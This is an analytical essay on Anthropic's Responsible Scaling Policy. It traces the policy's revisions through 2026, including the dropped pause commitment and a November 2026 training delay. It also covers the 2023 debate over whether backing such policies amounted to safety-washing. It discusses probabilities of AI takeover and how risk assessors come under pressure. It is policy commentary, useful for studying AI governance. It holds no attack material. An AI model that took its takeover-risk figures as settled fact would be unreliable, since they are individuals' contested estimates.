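| 2.1, March 2025 | | A threshold for models that help moderately resourced state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general commitment to pause | Regular risk reports, public safety goals and outside review in some cases |
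| 3.2, April 2026 | | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |

The change in version 3.0 matters more than the rest. In that version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company set out recommendations for the whole industry to keep catastrophic risk low, but added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Campos was right that the central commitment wouldn't bind once it became burdensome, but wrong about how it would end, because Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of using its escape clause.

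Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had considered keeping the old policy and invoking the clause when the time came. He decided against it because he doubted that anyone would be alarmed, and thought other developers would instead learn that a company could drop its commitments once they became inconvenient.

### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Karnofsky's first reason, given in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was that Anthropic couldn't build the ASL-4 safeguards in time. People at the company understood these to mean protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, and its leaders thought models that needed such protection might well arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the highest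 level of security as "currently not possible".

His second reason was that the old policy put pressure on the people assessing risk, because the company would have to stop if they decided that a model had crossed the next threshold. Karnofsky didn't think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities.

Campos's independent panel was meant to remove this conflict of interest. He wanted to take the assessment away from the company but keep the consequences of a high-risk finding. Karnofsky left the assessment with the company and removed the automatic pause, so that staff could report a high risk without halting their own employer. His solution may well produce more honest reports, but it no longer obliges anyone to stop when a report finds that a model is dangerous.

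Karnofsky's third reason was a "grey zone" in the evidence, where a developer can neither show that a risk is low nor persuade others that it is high. Anthropic's models had passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer rule out danger. It then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky expected the grey zone to last, and thought a company that paused in it would look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

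Under the rules Campos described, a developer that can't show a risk is acceptable has failed and must do more. Anthropic followed that rule in May 2025, when doing so led to safeguards it could put in place. It later changed the rule, which might have stopped the company for years at ASL-4.

Anthropic and Karnofsky explained the change differently. In version 3.0, the company attributed it to a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky agreed that a company shouldn't bind itself alone, but said the revision was primarily about design flaws, and that he didn't think of the race as a coordination problem. An agreement among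 the companies would address Anthropic's official reason, but it wouldn't remove the ambiguity in the evidence or the pressure on anyone whose findings could halt a company.

### What the old policy achieved and what replaced it

Karnofsky thought the old policy had done some good. He believed that without it, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to chemical and biological weapons jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). That work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public requirement got them to cooperate. He was less sure that the work had been worth so much effort. The policy also led Anthropic to invest more in security, though he worried that the focus on model weights had drawn attention away from more routine protections.

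Version 3.0 replaced the general promise to pause with public safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Karnofsky wanted goals that were ambitious but achievable, and Anthropic has met some of them. One was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, based on its own comparison.

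Anthropic also kept two conditional promises to delay, both for models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong protections and its own are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race where some developers lack strong protections.

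Campos had asked companies to separate what they would do alone from what would be enough, and to promise stronger measures if all the other large developers accepted them. Version 3.0 does roughly that. In it, Anthropic is more candid than in version 1.0 about what one company will do, and it commits to less.

### The reaction

Many readers felt that Anthropic had broken its promises. A Forum commenter thought LessWrong users had already made most of the important points, and quoted one of them. That user had expected the company to weaken its commitments, and was sadder that Karnofsky seemed to be avoiding responsibility for pushing governments to regulate.

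Commenters on LessWrong also argued about whether the original idea ever implied that one company would pause alone. One quoted an earlier description of such policies, in which developers would delay "if needed" to get protections in place, and thought it would be odd if this silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Another pointed out that the same piece discussed escape clauses and described most of the expected benefit as coming through government policy.

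The complaint predates version 3.0. After the Seoul summit of 2024, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit*, a LessWrong post about version 1.0, called Anthropic's presentation misleading because the policy didn't strictly require a pause and the company was unlikely to make one.

Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and said a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. But Anthropic had promised one in version 1.0, where it wrote "we commit to pause", and its summary of version 2.0 still described a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

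### Version 3.4 and the delay of November 2026

Some readers of version 3.0 wondered whether Anthropic would ever pause again. In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It goes slightly further in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, where it says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even where the policy doesn't require it.

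On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the security of its weights and its alignment (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). He called the delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said no security incident had prompted it. In his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted to slow it down.

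The delay is evidence against the view that Anthropic would never slow down without a binding rule. It also fits Karnofsky's view that a company needs the freedom to choose when to slow down. But Anthropic decided when the delay would start and what it was for, and if the work isn't good enough by January, Anthropic will decide whether to extend it.

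## The charge of safety-washing, and the answers of Christiano and Karnofsky

On 24 October 2023, the day before Campos published his criticism, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accused the people promoting RSPs of dishonesty. The two had co-founded Conjecture, a London AI company, and wanted an immediate halt to progress towards human-level AI. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) wrote that many people in AI safety privately wanted development to stop but publicly backed a policy that let it continue.

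Paul Christiano published his views on RSPs and pauses the same day, and Karnofsky followed on 27 October. Both held views close to those Leahy and Alfour had attributed to people like them.

### The accusation

Leahy and Alfour said they had too often heard people argue that a halt would be best but wasn't feasible, and that anyone who asked for one would sound extreme and lose influence over what was feasible. These people concluded that it was better to push for something smaller and be tactical about the rest, without telling outright lies. Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. They called it "lying for personal gain" because the people doing it gained influence.

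They also said they had often been told that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them and that there was an acceptable way to keep scaling. By their account, Dario Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position, and ARC Evals' talk of a middle ground had the same effect. They singled out Christiano for "the loudest silence" and said companies were using his RSPs "to safety-wash scaling".

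This second claim could be true even if nobody had lied, because a sincere supporter of RSPs could leave a minister believing that the experts were content for scaling to continue.

Leahy and Alfour said that anyone who thought a saner world would stop could easily prove them wrong by writing that in public. They wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy to go further and issue a press release saying that without a stop there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die.

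### Is it a lie to back the second-best policy?

Forum users disliked the post, which is listed there under the names Leahy and Gabe, and it ended up with −5 points. It did better on LessWrong, with 30 points, but Christiano's short reply there has 133.

The most popular Forum comment objected to the word "lying". Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage might campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That isn't dishonest unless they hide their preference for $20. Similarly, a person could think that a perfect society would pause and still spend their time promoting RSPs.

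This is a good reply to the charge that promoting RSPs was itself a lie, but it doesn't settle whether the people promoting them had been open about wanting more. One of the two critics later complained in *On Lies and Liars* that some readers had dismissed the issue by saying that lies of omission aren't lies.

On LessWrong, Eli Tyre proposed a narrower standard. He would call it a lie if someone who was asked point-blank about the risk of an AI takeover gave an answer implying that the risk was lower than they privately believed. Oliver Habryka offered a test case from a Senate hearing, where Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, had answered a question about catastrophic risks from AI with "I don't know". Habryka thought this seemed to count as a lie by Tyre's standard, which he didn't fully agree with, and Tyre himself was unsure. Ben Pace went through the exchange and concluded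 that Matheny had avoided the question, which Pace called hiding rather than lying. Others disagreed about what the senator had been asking. They were also guessing at what Matheny privately thought, which the accusation of lying depends on.

Another Forum commenter asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or in the labs' safety teams believed the proposed press release. If they didn't, the new norm would lead people to treat honest disagreement as secret dishonesty. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who said he was friendly with many of the people under attack, was an example of such disagreement. He put the overall chance of doom at roughly 35%, but thought that well-run RSPs, required by a regulator, could bring it below 5%, so he didn't believe that only a halt could get the risk under 10%.

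In reply, Hubinger said he would press a magic button that stopped progress for 50 years, but he saw no need for everyone to announce such views. He compared the situation to climate change. He thought scientists had helped that cause by saying the danger was real, and that pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it.

Some readers thought the critics had found a real problem but described it badly. Tyre agreed with almost everything in the post except its framing. He thought many people in AI policy said true things but left out beliefs that would damage their credibility, for example by talking about bioweapons and not about an AI takeover. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a LessWrong dialogue, one participant agreed that such silence makes it harder for everyone else to be honest. She had once made much the same complaint, but had grown more sympathetic to people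 working with government after moving to Washington.

### Money and a truck

A Forum commenter who didn't fully share the critics' suspicions wrote the longest defence of them. Amodei had recently implied in a podcast that he put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, but he hadn't said so in his Senate testimony. Anthropic had since accepted Amazon's promise of up to $4 billion. The commenter thought that much money gave a company a strong incentive to decide that "we're not at ASL-3 yet".

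This is a stronger objection than the one about lying, because it doesn't require anyone to be insincere. Anthropic ran the tests and interpreted the results, and a finding of ASL-3 would bring burdensome obligations. Even people who believed in the policy would have had a reason to read an ambiguous result leniently.

The critics had connections of their own. Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano at ARC, reported that a group called Control AI had hired a truck to circle Parliament Square in London with "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control" written on the back. Control AI's website didn't name its director on 18 October, but it later named Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture.

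The truck also played a video of Christiano giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover, so his estimate of the danger was public enough for a hostile campaign to use. Critics could still complain that he hadn't said clearly enough what he thought of a pause.

### Christiano's position

Christiano (2023) did say so in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He told LessWrong readers that he had written the post the week before because several people had asked for his views, and added, "I don't think I've ever hidden my views".

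He thought that developers weren't ready for very powerful AI and would have to pause at some point unless protections improved. In an ideal world, he thought, the safest course would be to pause at once. But he considered the current risk low enough that a company or country could defend carrying on if it had a good plan for detecting and reacting to danger.

Christiano favoured, in principle, a global, long-lasting and properly enforced pause that also covered the production of some computing hardware. He was much less sure about a Western pause on large training runs alone, because chips would keep piling up, letting developers catch up faster when the pause ended, and some of the work would move to countries with laxer rules. A Forum critic answered that training ever larger models is what draws investment into chips. That weakens Christiano's argument against a long ban, since investors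 would eventually stop paying for chips nobody could use. It is a weaker answer to his worry about a short ban, which investors could wait out.

Christiano said that RSPs were not a substitute for regulation, and that he would have serious reservations about them if he thought they made regulation harder. He expected them to make it easier, because they would give lawmakers existing practices to build on. He added that he wasn't an expert in policy and was relying partly on people who were.

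In the comments, one reader wanted companies to have to show that unknown dangers wouldn't cause a catastrophe before test results required them to stop. Christiano replied that nobody can move the burden of proof "by fiat", and that governments would need convincing. But Christiano, one of the main designers of RSPs, also saw a small but real risk before models reached Anthropic's ASL-3. He would have voted for a lower threshold than the one in the policy he was defending, or for stricter protections on anything bigger than LLaMA, a model Meta had released that February.

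### What a tenfold cut would mean

Christiano estimated that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, might cut risk tenfold. He conceded that people could reasonably object to private companies calling a remaining 1% risk of extinction "responsible".

If a tenfold cut leaves a 1% risk of extinction, the risk before the cut must have been 10%. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Christiano added that a more pessimistic person might expect a risk above 10% even if every developer had a very good RSP. That person can't also accept the tenfold figure, because the risk before the cut would have to be more than 100%.

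Several readers doubted the tenfold figure. One called it "wild", because even perfect tests would probably produce a pause of a few years at most, and that might not be enough if AI is very hard to make safe. Christiano explained that he was assuming international regulation, though he thought this needed much less political will than an immediate global moratorium. The figure reflected the chance of getting clear evidence of danger before a catastrophe. For it to hold, standards would have to return "unsafe" in more than 90% of the cases where a system really was unsafe.

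Suppose the starting risk is 10% and the tests catch nine dangers in ten. If governments and companies then deal successfully with every danger they catch, 1% remains. If they deal with only half, 5.5% remains, which is less than a twofold reduction. Christiano thought that almost all the risk came from failing to manage dangers after they had appeared. His figure therefore applies to a world that responds well to warnings, and is weak evidence of what a voluntary policy at one company would achieve.

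The sceptical reader had expected strong regulation to cut risk by a factor of about 1.15, and now expected a factor of about 1.25, which would reduce a 10% risk to 8%.

Another commenter pointed out that Christiano had elsewhere put a 15% chance on humanity ruining its future in some way other than a takeover during a period of very fast technological change, for instance by creating a permanent dystopia. Christiano agreed that an RSP couldn't address those risks. If the chance of a takeover is also 15%, and the two don't overlap, cutting the takeover risk tenfold lowers the total from 30% to 16.5%.

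### Anthropic's policy and the word "responsible"

Christiano called Anthropic's policy a significant step in the right direction. He liked that it specified which test results would trigger the move to ASL-3, and thought it well over 90% likely that this would happen before an irreversible catastrophe. He also valued the stated security goal and the requirement to define ASL-4 before scaling past ASL-3.

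He thought the tests were still very rough, and that outsiders would need trustworthy audits to be confident in the company's security. He also wanted "effective independent oversight" of changes to the policy, beyond publication and board approval.

Christiano was one of the trustees the board had to consult in that process. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the board had chosen the first trustees. He didn't stand to gain if Anthropic's shares rose, but he was assessing a kind of policy he had helped design, at a company he had a formal role in overseeing. In his post, he disclosed that he had been refining and advocating the idea, but he didn't mention that he was a trustee. He left the trust in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

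He was willing to give up the name. He thought it was good for companies to claim publicly that they were acting responsibly, because critics could then hold them to it, but bad if the word gave people a false sense of security. One LessWrong commenter accepted "responsible" but objected to "scaling", because it implied that scaling would continue and could be done safely, and suggested "Responsible training and deployment policy" instead. OpenAI avoided the term because a model's abilities can jump without much increase in scale. It eventually called its document a Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind chose Frontier Safety Framework, while Anthropic has kept the original name.

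The Forum critic who had disputed the point about chips said that RSPs had safety-washing "spelled all over them". The critic argued that Anthropic's policy covered only catastrophes that a model directly causes, so the company could keep scaling for as long as its own staff and trustees judged that risk acceptable, whatever other harm it did. The critic also said that RSPs supported regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it, because the companies' home-made framework would displace stricter and better-established methods if governments adopted it.

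Christiano had already said that the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer, which answers the charge of safety-washing as far as his own intentions go. But he could not control whether lawmakers would demand more, and the state laws passed since then mostly leave developers to write their own frameworks.

### Why Karnofsky didn't campaign for the pause he wanted

Three days later, Karnofsky wrote, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now." He thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI capable of transforming the world would arrive within a few years. If it arrived fairly soon on the current path, he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similarly bad, at between 10% and 90%. He thought that even decades of preparation might not be enough.

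His ideal pause would be global and backed by regulation. It would cover general improvements in AI capabilities, production of the chips most useful for large training runs, and better algorithms. It would end when researchers knew how to go somewhat further at negligible risk, and start again before the next dangerous step. The whole sequence might take decades.

The anonymous researcher in the Forum's pause debate had wanted to wait before pausing, so that safety researchers would have stronger models to study. Karnofsky thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models. He also worried about theft. If someone stole a model that was harmless today, better techniques might make it dangerous later, and nobody could take it back.

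He hesitated because campaigners might get only part of what they asked for. If only a few countries paused, researchers could move elsewhere. If a ban covered large training runs but not chips or algorithms, progress might be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. If the rules were easy to evade, the most careful people would drop out and leave the field to the least careful.

Karnofsky applied this reasoning to two cases. He thought a US law banning training runs beyond the current state of the art would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no international agreement, provided it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could put a limit on the risks. A pause by executive order, with patchy enforcement and a good chance that the next president would cancel it, seemed bad to him. He had little confidence in either judgement.

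The first case is close to what many pause campaigners were asking for, so Karnofsky disagreed with them less than it seemed. They differed mostly over whether campaigning would produce the good version or the bad one. He thought at least somebody should try it.

RSPs appealed to him because people who disagreed about the danger could all support them, including those who thought the risks were far-fetched, those who expected safety work to keep up, and those who cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. Once they all agreed that some conditions would justify a pause, they could argue about adding more.

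Campos objected that this was a compromise with only one side, since it offered nothing to people more worried than Karnofsky. Karnofsky replied that he had intended that, because compromising with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress. Another LessWrong commenter questioned whether compromise made sense at all, and wrote that someone facing a killer doesn't negotiate over how many limbs to give up.

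Karnofsky admitted that governments might treat RSPs as sufficient, but he thought the danger was fairly small. He reasoned that lawmakers would treat the companies' promises as a minimum if the public strongly supported regulation, and that even a weak conditional pause would be an improvement if it didn't. This leaves out the case in between, where voters want something done but have no strong view about what. A ready-made industry standard is most likely to be adopted instead of a stronger law in that case.

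### Public support, stigma and a marriage

Geoffrey Miller wrote the most popular Forum reply to Karnofsky, which received 58 points. He said recent surveys showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause, so a pause was more politically feasible than people in the field assumed. He also thought effective altruists relied too much on formal policy. He argued that if the public came to see work on human-level AI as shameful, people would stop wanting to fund, supply or do it, and regulators wouldn't have to close every loophole.

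Greenblatt accepted that people might support a pause on scaling. He doubted they would support the version Karnofsky wanted, because a hardware pause of more than ten years would probably dismantle companies like Nvidia, with large losses in jobs and share value. Survey questions about pausing AI don't usually mention those effects. Daniel Kokotajlo, posting as kokotajlod, thought the AI companies were already too powerful for an informal backlash to slow them much. Miller answered that the companies employed a few thousand people in a world of eight billion, and that most successful moral campaigns had begun as informal backlashes.

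Greg Colbourn found the first half of Karnofsky's post very close to his own views. He wondered how far the conflict of interest from Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president explained why he then supported RSPs. Colbourn also thought that someone with so much influence over Open Philanthropy's grants should have spoken out more.

Karnofsky disclosed the interest in his opening lines, and it doesn't make his arguments wrong. But his case against campaigning rested on guesses about how partial pauses would turn out, and he said he wasn't confident in them. A personal interest can easily sway guesses like these, and readers can't check whether it did.

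### How much of the charge the two posts answered

Leahy and Alfour had asked people to state their preference in public. Christiano and Karnofsky both did, so neither could fairly be accused of hiding his view after that. Christiano qualified his preference more, since he also thought it defensible to continue AI development for the time being.

Their answers also showed that the critics had guessed roughly right about what Christiano and Karnofsky wanted. ARC Evals had presented RSPs in September without saying that one of their main designers thought an immediate pause would be safest in an ideal world. Karnofsky, whom METR thanks for help with the framing and language, conceded that people might mistake his not advocating a pause for opposition to one. This is weak evidence of lying, but it suggests that readers of the original proposal had missed something important.

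The posts did less to counter the effects, because the politicians and journalists Leahy and Alfour wanted to reach were unlikely to read a clarification on the Forum. One LessWrong commenter thought Christiano's preference for a global pause should be "shouted from the rooftops", because the public would take "responsible scaling policy" as a promise that continuing AI development was safe. Wasil praised Karnofsky for saying loudly that regulation was necessary, and wished ARC and Anthropic had done the same.

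ARC Evals' revision of its page only partly addressed readers' worry that it would seem to recommend conditional pauses over an immediate one, even if the immediate pause could be made global and reliable. In a footnote, ARC Evals acknowledges this worry and links to Christiano's views, but adds that opinions within the team vary. A policymaker who read the main text would learn that RSPs don't replace regulation, but would have to follow the footnote's link to find out that Christiano thought a global pause would be safer.

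Neither post answered the worry about Amazon's money. Christiano came closest when he asked for audits and independent oversight, but he didn't discuss how investors' expectations might influence the people interpreting the tests. In 2026, Karnofsky described pressure to find that models fell below the next threshold, which suggests that the commenter was right to worry.
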